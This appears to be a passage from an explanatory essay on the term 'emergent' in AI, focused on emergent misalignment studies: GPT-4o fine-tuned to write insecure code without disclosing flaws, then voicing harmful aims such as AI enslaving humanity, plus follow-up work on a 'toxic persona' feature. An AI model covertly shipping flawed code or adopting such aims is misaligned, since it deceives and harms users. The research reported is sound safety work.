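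The circuit would be more useful for predicting an ability that no network has yet shown. To do that, a researcher would need to recognise the mechanism while it was still too weak to affect the answers, and know what it would do once it was stronger. This is feasible for modular addition because the task is simple and a single circuit solves it. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to this task and that larger models would need general ones.

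### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave the word a further use in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

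The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become misaligned in other ways. The broader misalignment seems to depend on the assistant harming an unsuspecting user, as it did in the original examples.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, refer to a pre-publication survey in which experts found the result highly surprising. They also produced the effect in models with only half a billion weights, so it is not limited to large models, and "emergent" cannot have Wei and colleagues' meaning here. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the misalignment did appear rather suddenly during training, together with an abrupt change in the weights.

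Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They broke the model's activations down into features and compared them before and after the extra training. Several features that had become more active corresponded to personas, or kinds of character. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers less frequent. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

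This suggests why such narrow training had such broad effects. The model had already learned from ordinary text how malicious characters talk. Strengthening that feature makes both flawed code and malicious answers to other questions more likely. So the training could strengthen an existing tendency instead of creating a new one for each kind of question.

The explanation is much less complete than the one for modular addition. The interventions are good evidence that the feature influences the answers, but they do not trace every step from the feature to the words, or fully explain why training strengthens a general persona instead of making the model malicious only about code. The researchers found that many different misaligned answers have a common cause, which does not explain the misalignment away. It would have been explained away if, for example, the graders had misread garbled text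 as alarming answers.

Whether the label "emergent" still fits depends on which of its usual meanings is intended. If it means that nobody trained the model to behave this way, it fits as well as before, because finding the feature does not change what was in the 6,000 examples. If it means that the model learned nothing relevant from its data, it was probably never right, because the persona seems to come from the text the model was first trained on. If it means that nobody expected the behaviour, it was right at the beginning of 2025. A company that trains a model on bad medical advice today has good reason to expect wider misalignment, mainly because Betley and colleagues published their result, which they did before anyone had found the feature.
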